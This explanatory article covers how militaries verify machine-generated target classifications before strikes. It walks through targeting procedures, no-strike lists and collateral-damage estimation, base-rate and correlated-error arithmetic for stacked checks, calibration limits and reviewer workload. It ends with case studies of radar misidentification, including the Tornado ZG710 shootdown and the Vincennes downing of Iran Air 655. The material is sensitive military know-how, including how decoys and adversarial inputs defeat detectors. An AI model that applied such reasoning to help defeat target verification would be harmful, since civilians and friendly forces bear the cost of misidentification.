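# Verifying machine target classifications before a strike decision

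## What a target classification is and where it is checked

A target classification is a label that marks an object, a place or a person as something armed forces may attack. People have always produced such labels, as when a lookout calls an approaching ship hostile. Software now produces them too, from radar returns, aerial images, phone data and intelligence databases, and staffs struggle to examine so many one by one. Verification means finding out whether a label is true before anyone fires. Authorisation is the separate decision to strike. A commander can authorise a strike on an unverified building, or refuse to strike one correctly classified as an enemy headquarters because too many families live next door.

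A target label rests on several judgements, which *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) separates into legal qualification, classification, and identification and location. Legal qualification determines which kinds of people or objects the law allows a force to attack, such as active members of a certain armed group. Classification determines whether a particular person or object belongs to one of those kinds. Identification and location come last, when somebody has to find that person or object and be sure it is the one in the sights. Good work on one judgement does not make up for bad work on another. Wolf imagines a staff that studies a factory carefully and correctly concludes that it is a military objective, but then orders the pilots to fly too high to tell it from the civilian factories nearby.

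### From detection to strike

"Kill chain" is the military term for the steps from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting manual, describes these steps in detail. Other forces divide them differently but do much the same work.

Suppose satellite images show a walled compound with lorries coming and going at night, and an analyst or a program proposes that it is a missile store. An analyst who finds the evidence weak can reject the proposal. Otherwise, staff open an electronic folder on the compound, with its own identification number, and gather intelligence, legal and planning material in it. Once the folder meets the command's quality standards, the compound goes on a list of candidate targets.

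Intelligence agencies may then vet the candidate by looking again at what the place is and what it does. Vetting is the step in the written procedure that comes closest to verification, but it is optional. The manual reserves it for targets that the commander thinks are at high risk of mischaracterisation or may serve civilians as well as soldiers, on the grounds that vetting everything would strain the agencies and take attention from the doubtful cases. The agencies can tell the commander how uncertain the target is, but they cannot veto an attack. The weakness is that somebody must suspect an error before anybody looks for it, so a compound that everyone confidently takes for a missile store will not seem to need vetting.

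The next step is validation, usually by a board. Its members ask whether striking the compound would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders governing when forces may fire. They can reject the compound, accept it, or accept it with restrictions, such as a ban on cluster munitions. The board reasons largely from the folder, so validation is not the same as verification. If the folder wrongly describes a school as a missile store, the board can reason correctly and still approve a strike on the school.

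A different safeguard is the no-strike list, a register of protected places such as hospitals, schools, embassies, mosques and refugee camps. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), since replaced by a newer edition, required commands to compare their target lists with the no-strike list whenever either changed, and to check every target against the latest no-strike list before an attack. If a target was on the list, the strike had to wait until the regional commander or a designated officer removed the target from it. The instruction made exceptions where troops were taking fire from the place, or where intelligence confirmed its military use and time was short. A place can be listed for reasons of policy as well as law, so attacking a listed place is not always unlawful, as a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine (2016) makes clear.

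The list protects only sites that someone has entered correctly. The 2015 instruction required staff to outline a school or clinic inside a military base as a separate facility and to assume that it served a protected purpose unless someone confirmed otherwise.

Analysts also estimate collateral damage, the incidental harm the attack would cause to civilians and civilian property. The American method has five levels. At each one, the analyst works out how far the weapon's effects could reach and whether anything protected lies within that distance. If nothing does, the estimate is low and the analysis stops. Otherwise, the analyst moves to a finer level, and the last level produces an estimate of casualties. The 2015 instruction called for images no more than 90 days old, or 180 with a waiver, so this work can lead someone new to look at the site.

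But damage analysts look mainly at the target's surroundings. In 2015 the Joint Chiefs of Staff reworded the first of the method's basic questions to show that positive identification of the target was not primarily the damage analyst's job. They also noted that the limit on the age of images set no timetable for updating the intelligence database. The target's classification also affects which civilians analysts count. They include civilians inside the target's own outline when the site is "dual-use", meaning that both soldiers and civilians use it. If the record lists a school as a purely military building, analysts may not count the civilians inside, so even a careful estimate can be too low.

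The commander then approves, rejects or amends the list of targets. If the expected civilian harm exceeds set limits, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. After approval, orders go to the units, whose planners and crews have the last chance to stop the strike. The instruction gave every commander, observer, weapons operator and intelligence analyst an inherent responsibility to locate the target accurately and identify it. A crew's ability to do this depends on what it can see, and a crew that releases a coordinate-guided bomb from a distance may see only a roof.

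### Planned targets and fleeting ones

The compound is a case of deliberate targeting, in which staff choose and prepare targets in advance, often from a standing database. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up during operations, usually within the current day and often within minutes. Suppose a drone's camera picks up a lorry carrying what looks like a missile launcher. The American manual compresses the work of dealing with it into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess.

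In the "find" step, the operators can discard the lorry, enter it on the no-strike list, pass it to the deliberate planners or keep watching because they do not yet know what it is. To fix it, they use more sensors to establish what it is and exactly where it is. They then track it, and if they lose sight of it they normally have to fix it again, since the next lorry they see may be a different one. The "target" step includes validation, the legal review, the no-strike check, the damage estimate and the decision to attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general standards of intelligence as in deliberate targeting but accept less detail. They also note that a single aircraft with both sensors and weapons may carry out every step from finding to engaging, with a much shorter approval process. In that case, hardly anyone other than the people who first judged what the lorry was may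 check that judgement.

Fixing a target is supposed to yield positive identification, which means the force is as certain as its own rules require that the target is what it takes it to be. The American definition lists means of identification, among them visual recognition, electronic signals and "identification, friend or foe" equipment, which sends a coded challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The definition gives no percentage for the certainty required, and the 2015 instruction left each command to set its own requirements, so "we have positive identification" can mean different amounts of evidence in different operations. Most of the listed means are also better at showing what a thing physically is than what people use it for, so they suit a tank better than a building.

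For planned targets, the manual describes the same six steps as steps that "simply confirm, verify, and validate previous decisions", though they can lead to a change or a cancellation. Allies differ on how much fresh identification this requires. In a reservation to NATO doctrine, Italy stated that positive identification during the execution phase is always required only for dynamic targeting. Many people may therefore review the compound over months without anyone looking at it again at the end, while the lorry gets a current but hurried check by a few people. The long preparation helps only if someone uses part of it to check again what the compound is.

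### Four kinds of machine output

Machines put labels on targets in different forms, and the form affects what can go wrong.

A radar track is a computer's record of one moving object's position, height, course and speed. The system or its operator labels the track as friendly, hostile, civilian or unknown. When the label is wrong, the object is usually real but misidentified. A crew can shoot down an airliner or friendly jet that was wrongly labelled hostile, or let through a missile that was wrongly labelled friendly. They may have only minutes or less to decide.

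A recognition model draws a box around part of an image and attaches a class and a confidence score, such as "tank, 0.87". The box may actually contain a bus or a shadow. The model may also miss a real tank, and then the screen shows nothing for a reviewer to question. If the model is well calibrated, it is right 87 times in 100 when it gives a score of 0.87, but calibration can change with the place. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. If it were trained on Houston, it would not necessarily work in Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks different. The paper adds that operators cannot always see when performance has dropped.

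A program scores a person by comparing data about their behaviour with data about people whom analysts already suspect, and rating how well they match. Wolf uses the example of Lavender, a system that, according to the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine, gave most residents of Gaza a rating from 1 to 100 and proposed those above a threshold as militants; the facts of that report are in dispute. Such a system can wrongly name a civilian whose life looks like a fighter's in the data. How often that happens depends on the base rate, the share of real fighters among everyone scored. A soldier who meets a stranger in uniform needs only to classify him, but a force working from a list of names must also find the right man, and somebody else may be at the location it has for him.

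The last kind is a site drawn from a database. American forces have kept such records in the Modernized Integrated Database, which gives each facility an identification number, coordinates and a code for its function, with separate codes for hospitals, schools and museums. The Joint Chiefs of Staff listed faults for checkers to look for in no-strike entries: a city centre's coordinates in place of the building's own, several identification numbers for one place, a name and number that do not match, and a wrong function code. A correct record can also become wrong over the years because the building's users have changed. Software that ranks such a record among today's targets makes an old judgement look current. A force can also hold a correct record of one building and hit another. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, American aircraft struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because, as Wolf recounts,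 the force had mistaken it for a different building.

### Who acts on the label

The effect of a wrong classification depends on the type of system that uses it. A decision-support system gathers data and proposes or ranks targets for people who decide. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, compare the effects of the same error in both. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it attacks unless something prevents it. If a decision-support system makes that mistake, harm follows only if a person believes the output and acts on it, so preventing harm depends on whether that person can challenge the output in practice.

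The same machine can either leave the decision to engage to an operator or make it itself. Blanchard and Bruun cite the American Patriot air-defence system, which has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage the target the system has selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. Switching to auto-fire doesn't make the classification any more or less accurate, but it removes a person who might have caught an error.

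Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not the software that recommends targets, on the presumption that such software preserves human judgement. They reject that presumption. In their illustration, an analyst receives a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, sources and a damage estimate, so the system has shaped the choice before the analyst sees it. The analyst can at least read the sources, if there is time.

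Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. The more familiar error is acting on a wrong alert, but people also fail to act because no alert came. For example, command screens can show the no-strike list as a map overlay, and an officer who sees no mark over a building may treat that as clearance. Rosen and Anderson-Samways expect the bias to reduce independent verification most where a system combines several steps of analysis into one recommendation and the pace is high.

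Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's output even when it is right. A crew that distrusts a correct "civilian" label may fire on an airliner, even though distrusting the machine can look like healthy caution. Telling reviewers to trust the machine less will therefore prevent some errors and cause others, unless they can also tell correct labels from incorrect ones.

Checking a target classification requires evidence from outside the label. An officer who studies the image the model processed may notice a bus where the model found a tank, but if the image is out of date, both will be wrong. A second analyst who reads the same outdated record will make the same mistake. An independent check is one that does not tend to be wrong in the same cases as the classification, such as a new photograph of the compound or a call to somebody who can see its gate. The number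 of people who approved a strike is therefore a poor guide to how well anyone verified the target. A better guide is the evidence the reviewer had that the machine had not already used.

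## How much a second check adds

The value of a second check depends mainly on how rare real targets are and on whether the check makes mistakes on the same objects as the first one. In an invented example, a force runs a detector over 10,000 objects, of which 200 are real targets. The detector flags 90% of the real targets and wrongly flags 5% of everything else.

### Why most flags can be wrong

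The detector flags 180 of the 200 real targets and 490 (5%) of the 9,800 other objects, so only 180 of its 670 flags, or 27%, are correct. Its maker could still truthfully advertise that it finds 90% of targets and clears 95% of other objects.

Bayes' rule gives the answer for any such figures. Let π stand for the base rate, s for the share of real targets that the detector flags, and q for the share of non-targets that it flags. An object is both real and flagged with probability sπ. It is both a non-target and flagged with probability q(1 − π). Every flagged object falls into one of these groups, so the chance that a flagged object is real is sπ divided by the total. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025), which applies the rule to mass screening for suspects, writes it this way:

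P(target | flag) = sπ / (sπ + q(1 − π))

In the example that is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.049), or 0.27.

The same rule is easier to extend to several checks when it is written in odds. The odds that an object is a real target start at 200 to 9,800, or 1 to 49. A flag multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, s/q, which here is 0.90/0.05 = 18. The odds become 18 to 49, which is again 27%. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on tools that predict violent re-arrest, uses this relation to work out how selective a flag must be. At a base rate of 1%, a tool must be at least 99 times as likely to flag a true case as a false one for half its flags to be right. At the example's 2%, the ratio must be at least 49, and the detector's is 18.

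People tend to misjudge how likely a positive result is to be right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the example of breast screening. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers and clears 90% of healthy women, only about 7% of women who test positive once have cancer. Patients, and sometimes expert clinicians, confuse the share of cancers a test detects with the share of positive results that are right. An officer who hears that a detector "catches 90%" can make the same mistake and treat each flag as 90% certain.

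The base rate also depends on where a force points the detector. Over a district with 20 real targets among 10,000 objects, the same machine would produce 18 true flags and 499 false ones, so 3.5% of its flags would be right. The base rate is much lower in a search for terrorist plots across a whole population. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* reports a rough estimate by security expert Bruce Schneier of tens of millions of false alarms for every real threat.

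The example assumes a fixed number of objects to sort, but a recognition model can draw any number of boxes on a real image. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, asks how many non-objects there are in an empty image. Testers therefore often count false alarms per empty image. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (2026) did this for models that look for lost people in forests. On pictures with nobody in them, one model, GLIP, drew about 21 false "person" boxes per image at a low score threshold. Further training on suitable images greatly reduced the number. According to the paper, detectors with similar overall accuracy can differ widely in how many false alarms they produce, so a single accuracy figure gives a staff little idea of how many flags it will have to review.

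### When both checks make the same mistakes

Suppose everything the detector flags goes to a second check with the same error rates. If its errors are independent of the detector's, the second check passes 162 of the 180 real targets and about 25 of the 490 false ones, so 87% of the targets it passes are real. The second check again multiplies the odds by 18, bringing them to 324 to 49.

Now suppose the second check automatically repeats half of the detector's false positives, perhaps because both misclassify lorries carrying pipes as missile launchers. Those 245 objects all pass. The second check also passes 5% of the other 245, or about 12. With the 162 real targets, that makes 419 objects, so only about 39% of the objects that pass are real targets. The second check has multiplied the odds that an object is a real target by 1.7 instead of 18.

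Testing the second check alone would not reveal the overlap, because it could still wrongly flag exactly 5% of all 9,800 non-targets if it made fewer mistakes on those the detector had cleared. Testers need to run both checks on the same objects and compare their mistakes. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) defines the error correlation that such a test measures by marking each model 1 where it is wrong and 0 where it is right, then correlating the two lists. If both checks wrongly flag a share q of non-targets, and their errors on non-targets have an ordinary correlation of ρ, the second check will pass a share q + ρ(1 − q) of the detector's false positives. At a correlation of 0.5, it repeats about half of them. Even at 0.1, only about 70% of the objects that pass both checks are real targets, and at 0.3 about half are.

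Error correlations of this size and larger are common. Li and colleagues trained several kinds of model on small sets of everyday images and found that two image networks of the same type tended to fail together, but their errors correlated only weakly with those of other kinds of model. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) reports a similar pattern in detectors of AI-generated pictures. Two detectors with the same architecture but different training disagreed on 14% of images, compared with an average of 34% across all pairs. The paper therefore describes its five detectors as three.

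In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) measured the effect of a second model more directly, by testing object detectors on images from a driving simulator. One model, YOLOv8n, was wrong on about 19% of objects, counting both missed objects and false detections. When they added YOLOv5n, a model from the same family, both were wrong on about 16%. With FCOS, which has a different design, that fell to about 8%. But with SSD, also of a different design, it was about 15%, hardly better than with YOLOv5n. A different design is therefore a reason to hope for independent errors, but a force would still have to measure how often both models are wrong.

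Nagao and Machida also gave one model images from five cameras mounted side by side on the simulated car. For about 10% of objects, all five results were wrong, compared with about 4% when five different models processed a single image. The cameras were at most 1.2 metres apart, so the experiment doesn't show how much a photograph from another direction or another day would add.

Language models also share many errors, which matters because companies now market decision-support software built around them, as Probasco and colleagues describe. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice answers from 71 models on one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. More accurate models matched more often when both were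 wrong, even if different companies had built them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84% of legal questions right, while the best single model got 91%. At least one model had the right answer on 98% of questions, but the majority did not always choose it.

However, the overlap between models' predictions measured in one setting can overstate the overlap in another, and presumably understate it too. *Reducing False Positives in Strong-Lens Searches with Generalized-Mean Consensus of Machine-Learning Ensembles* (2026) tested combined models in a search for rare galaxies whose gravity bends the light of objects behind them. On simulated data, adding models beyond the first few did not reduce false positives, because their predictions were so alike. On real observations, which were more varied, the combined models beat the best single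 one.

A person may be a better second check on a machine than another machine is. *LAION-C* (2025) compared vision models with people who classified distorted images for themselves. The overlap in their mistakes scored between 0.15 and 0.45, where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 means mistakes on exactly the same images. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among three leading language models, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Neither result covers reviewers who see the machine's label first and so are open to automation bias.

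### Adding an enemy

The example so far assumes that nobody is trying to deceive the detector. Suppose the enemy puts out 200 decoys, objects made to look like real targets, and the detector flags 90% of them as targets. It then flags 180 decoys in addition to the 670 objects it flagged before, and the share of flags that are correct falls from 27% to 21%.

As in the better case above, the second check's errors on ordinary objects are independent of the detector's. If decoys fool it as often as they fool the detector, it passes 162 decoys, 162 real targets and about 25 ordinary false positives, so real targets make up about 46% of what it passes. If only 5% of decoys fool it, it passes 9 decoys, and the share of real targets rises to about 83%. A heat sensor might do that well against plywood tanks photographed from above, unless the enemy has put heaters inside them.

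The decoys raise the detector's false-positive rate over all non-targets only from 5% to 6.7%. But if both checks respond to the same features, nearly half of the objects that pass both are plywood decoys. Testers who correctly found the checks' errors independent on ordinary traffic would have had no warning of this, because errors that are independent on one set of objects may not be once an enemy changes the set.

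### What tighter checking misses

Each extra check that must agree also discards some real targets. The detector alone misses 20 of the 200 real targets, and requiring a second check to agree raises the misses to 38. A staff could instead accept an object if either check flags it, but the second check would then have to examine all 10,000 objects. With independent errors and no decoys, the choices compare as follows.

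| Rule | Real targets passed | False positives passed | Share right | Real targets missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 180 | 490 | 27% | 20 |
| Two checks must agree | 162 | 25 | 87% | 38 |
| Three checks must agree | 146 | 1 | 99% | 54 |
| Either of two checks is enough | 198 | 956 | 17% | 2 |

Published experiments show the same tradeoff between false positives and missed detections. In *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026), requiring two detectors of AI-made images to agree cut false positives from 28% to 2% on a set of 400 images. Requiring agreement between the two most dissimilar detectors eliminated false positives, but the pair found only 7.5% of the AI-made images. Dissimilar detectors seldom make the same mistakes, but they may also seldom agree on the cases they are meant to detect.

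In Nagao and Machida's simulation, the overall detection accuracy score fell from 0.522 for one model to 0.410 when all five had to agree. Accepting any detection made by at least two of four models gave 0.609, slightly above the best single model's 0.588. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, a looser rule that took the highest score from any detector let in one detector's 396 false positives, and its accuracy was 23 percentage points lower than that of a learned combination.

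Raising a single detector's threshold also makes it miss more real targets. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* models a system that flags people who match a required number of attributes. Raising that number loses few true targets until the requirement exceeds what a true target typically matches. Beyond that point, the share of true targets the system catches falls exponentially.

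The harm from missing a target depends on what the target is. A real missile launcher may fire if a crew discards it, while analysts who set aside a doubtful compound can usually keep watching it and decide later. It is therefore easier to require several checks to agree for buildings than for incoming missiles.

### What a confidence score is worth

A staff might use the detector's confidence scores to find the doubtful flags and examine only those, instead of adding a second check. This works only if the detector is well calibrated.

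The usual measure is expected calibration error. Testers sort a model's answers into bins by score, say 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1. In each bin they take the gap between the average score and the share of answers that were right. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |a_b − c_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, a_b is the share of answers in the bin that were right and c_b is their average score. Suppose a model gives 100 answers. Sixty have an average score of 0.9, and 48 of those (80%) are right. The other 40 have an average score of 0.6, and 24 of those (60%) are right. The error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

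Lane, who works at the British defence company QinetiQ, lists seven weaknesses of this measure. One is that a useless model can score perfectly. In the invented example, 2% of the objects are targets, so a program that gave every object a score of 0.02 would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone find a target. Averaging also hides a badly calibrated bin among good ones, so Lane suggests that a variant that uses only the largest gap may be best for safety-critical uses. Objects that a detector misses get no score, so a well-calibrated detector can still overlook many targets.

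Calibration can fail merely because targets are rarer in the field than in the test. Suppose engineers test the invented detector on a set in which half the objects are real targets. About 95% of its flags are right, so a score of 0.95 on every flag is perfectly calibrated. With the same error rates, only 27% of its flags are right among the original 10,000 objects. It still gives each flag a score of 0.95, so its calibration error rises from zero to 0.68.

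Changes in the images also make calibration worse. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on two detectors for self-driving cars, using a data set that artificially degrades the sensor inputs in ten ways. The calibration error rose from 8.6% to 13.0% for the camera-based detector, and from 15.5% to 22.5% for the detector using lidar, which measures distance by laser. A standard correction, fitted on normal data separately for each class of object, reduced the errors to 3.0% and 1.9% on normal inputs, but only to 7.4% and 7.1% on degraded ones. The paper's own method, which lowers confidence when an input looks unfamiliar, did only slightly better on degraded inputs, with errors of 7.2% and 6.9%. It helped more when the camera detector was calibrated in Boston and tested in Singapore, where the error was 3.6%, compared with 5.1% for the standard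 correction.

A model's confidence can become much less reliable on unfamiliar images. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), a model for reading digits had a calibration error of about 1.5 on familiar kinds of image and 16.2 on a new kind. The US Air Force had the same problem in a targeting experiment, where an algorithm was right about 25% of the time but 90% confident, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

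Recalibrating for new conditions requires correctly labeled examples from those conditions. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of how detectors cope with unfamiliar data, points out that common techniques assume such examples are available. A force entering new territory may not have them, and it can get the correct labels only by checking objects some other way.

An enemy can make a detector perform far worse than its test score, which is an average over the objects in the test, by choosing objects that the detector handles badly. ARI, a policy group that wants Congress to set limits on autonomous weapons, argues in a 2026 paper that if a system reliably gives the same output for the same input, a capable opponent can study it and then build inputs that produce the wrong output. A good decoy will probably get a high confidence score, while a camouflaged launcher gets a low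 one. Reviewing only the low-scoring flags would then let the decoys through, and raising the threshold would discard the launcher first.

### How long the reviewers need

If a system proposes 1,000 targets a day and an analyst needs 20 minutes to examine each one properly, review takes about 333 analyst-hours a day. That requires 42 analysts, each reviewing for eight uninterrupted hours. Ten analysts working the same hours would have under five minutes per target. Requiring a second person to examine every target separately would double the analyst-hours.

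Reviewers spend much of this time on false positives. Reviewing the 670 flags in the invented example, without decoys, would take about 223 hours, including 163 on objects that are not targets. An automatic second check with independent errors would leave about 187 objects to review, which would take 62 hours, but it would add 18 missed targets. If the second check repeated half of the detector's false positives, the reviewers would still need 140 hours.

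ARI proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon engages, with waivers for commanders and exceptions for urgent defence. It reasons, partly from a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, that people need at least about three seconds to grasp a situation and gain little after about seven. Five seconds for each of 1,000 targets comes to less than an hour and a half, compared with 333 hours at 20 minutes each. Five seconds would give an operator a chance to notice something obviously wrong on the screen, but not to obtain a new photograph or telephone a witness. ARI itself calls the minimum a precondition for oversight rather than a guarantee.

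Probasco and colleagues argue that the number and speed of decisions should match the quality of the process behind them and the risk involved. For the staff facing 1,000 proposals, that means finding more analysts or striking fewer targets. More analysts can examine more targets at once, but each examination still takes 20 minutes, which is fast enough for a walled compound but too slow for a lorry that will drive away in ten minutes.

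## Radar identification errors from the Vincennes to the present

Air-defence crews have even less time, because an aircraft or missile closing on a radar site or ship may be a minute away. In that time they can check the track's height, course and speed, ask a headquarters or another crew what it sees, call the aircraft by radio, and send it an electronic challenge.

### How identification friend or foe works

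In identification friend or foe (IFF), an interrogator on the ground, a ship or an aircraft sends an electronic challenge, and the approaching aircraft's transponder replies with a code. Modes 1 and 2 carry unencrypted military codes. Mode 3 carries codes that air traffic controllers assign, which both airliners and warplanes can send. Mode 4 is encrypted, so an enemy cannot easily imitate it, and Mode 5 is its replacement.

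A correct encrypted reply to a Mode 4 challenge is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because an enemy missile, an airliner and a friendly jet with a broken transponder will all fail to reply. The challenging force's own interrogator may also lack the current codes or pick up another aircraft's reply, and its computer may fail to attach a valid reply to the right track.

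### The Tornado over Kuwait

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, two Royal Air Force Tornado jets were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. An American Patriot battery shot down the second jet, ZG710, as it began its descent, killing both crew members. The Patriot crew believed the jet was an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's transmissions, and fired in self-defence.

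The Patriot's computer labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF board of inquiry's findings. The computer compared each track's flight profile and other characteristics with stored criteria. These criteria were very broad because they had to cover many anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and the jet met them as it started its descent. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

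The crew's check of the classification was not independent. They challenged the track by IFF, got no answer and fired, but the computer had already counted the lack of an IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile. A single fault in the Tornado thus contributed to the classification and then seemed to confirm it. The board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the launch.

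It is less clear why the Tornado did not reply. Groundcrew had tested its Mode 4 before engine start and found it working, and an RAF missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft had logged no fault. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any challenge during the mission. It thought the most likely cause was a power failure that might not trigger a cockpit warning. Crews had procedures for flying home without IFF, but this crew could follow them only if they knew their IFF had failed.

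The battery's Mode 4 interrogator worked, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft used. The board counted this as a contributory factor. The codes would have helped only if the Tornado's transponder could still reply in Mode 1, which it could not have done without power.

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading straight at them. FlightGlobal reported that they were monitoring up to 50 tracks at the time and described them as newly trained. The Ministry of Defence called them fully trained but added in its summary that their training had focused on generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on recognizing false alarms. Instructors had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and such training is likely to produce automation bias.

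The aircraft's track and the battalion headquarters were two further sources of evidence that could have corrected the crew's mistake. The board judged that if the crew had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting is dangerous when the missile is real, so this option depends on how likely that is. The battalion headquarters had a wider picture of the aircraft in the area. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and its crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board thought that with a better picture, the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working.

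The commander who reviewed the board's work recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF challenge and reply with a control authority after take-off, and that engineers modify the Tornado to give a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. By May 2004 the ministry was carrying out these recommendations and the board's own. Both changes would reveal a failure while there was still time to act on it, so a crew who learned over Iraq that their transponder had failed could arrange a safe way home.

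### Two mistakes in 41,000 flights

ZG710 was one of two friendly aircraft that Patriot batteries shot down during the invasion. The other was a US Navy F/A-18 that a battery mistook for a ballistic missile. Its pilot, Nathan White, was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, according to The Register (2004), and died instantly. In a third incident, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked an American fighter, whose pilot bombed the battery's radar. The pilot believed the radar belonged to an enemy missile site.

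The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined all three incidents and found that there was often too little data to establish exact causes. Patriot crews engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, and the Board put the ratio at 4,000 friendly flights to each enemy missile.

This is an extreme case of the base-rate problem. Patriot crews wrongly engaged only two aircraft in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000. But they engaged only eleven targets in total, so those two errors match the 18% friendly-fire rate reported by the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, which the Army considered unacceptable. With the same numbers of missiles and flights, reducing that share to 1% would have required an error rate of about one in 450,000 flights.

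The Board found that Mode 4 identification friend or foe (IFF) had performed "very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and its members were puzzled that nobody had been determined enough to fix it. They also found that the links between Patriot batteries, warships and radar aircraft were not nearly good enough for one crew to correct another's mistake.

Finally, they thought the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks better than skies full of friendly aircraft. An Army briefing had made a similar point about Patriot officers, who had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and whose skills in tracking aircraft had partly weakened, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

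The Board recommended repairing Mode 4, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft, and changing the software, displays and training to give operators more control. More operator control can slow the response, and a crew facing many missiles at once may need the speed of automatic operation. The Board expected future crews to face missiles and aircraft together. Operator control also helps only if the crew has information besides the computer's label to judge by. A crew cut off from headquarters, as the one that shot down ZG710 nearly was, would have gained little from an extra confirmation step.

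### What the Vincennes crew had on their screens

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing about 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system, which connected its radar, computers and missiles, provided largely correct data, but the crew misread them.

Aegis did not identify the aircraft as an airliner, although later accounts sometimes claim it did. In a review included in the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that Aegis was never meant to identify types of aircraft and left that judgement to people. The ship's recordings show the aircraft climbing steadily from the airfield at Bandar Abbas and replying in Mode 3 with the code 6760. These data fitted an airliner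 but were not conclusive, because a warplane could have sent the same code.

The Vincennes crew assigned the identification labels. An operator first entered the track as "unknown, assumed enemy", following a standing order for aircraft coming from Iran. More than 1,000 commercial flights a week crossed the Gulf area, but Iranian fighters had also become more active at Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airfield.

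An IFF error then led the crew to identify the unknown aircraft as an F-14 fighter. The identification supervisor selected the airliner's track as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol moved with the airliner, but the area from which his set accepted replies stayed over the airfield because an operator had to move it by hand. The set picked up a single Mode 2 reply with the code 1100, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. Investigators thought the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, since atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far that day. The supervisor announced an F-14, and a colleague put that label on the large screens. The main Aegis recordings contain no Mode 2 reply for the track.

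Altitude could have cast doubt on the label, but the large screens could not show it, so operators had to read it from a small text display at their consoles. Shortly before Captain Will Rogers fired, a petty officer began reporting that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, when it was climbing past 12,000 feet. The officer advising Rogers on air defence had the correct figure on his console but passed on the report without checking it. He told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he had worked with and trusted. Navy medical experts suggested that the petty officer, convinced that he was watching an F-14, had unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief.

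Rogers knew of the aircraft as a possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds, but General George Crist, the regional commander, estimated that Rogers had less than a minute to decide. Rogers was also fighting Iranian gunboats, with one of his guns out of action. When an officer called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. The crew had an airline timetable, but the flight was running 27 minutes late.

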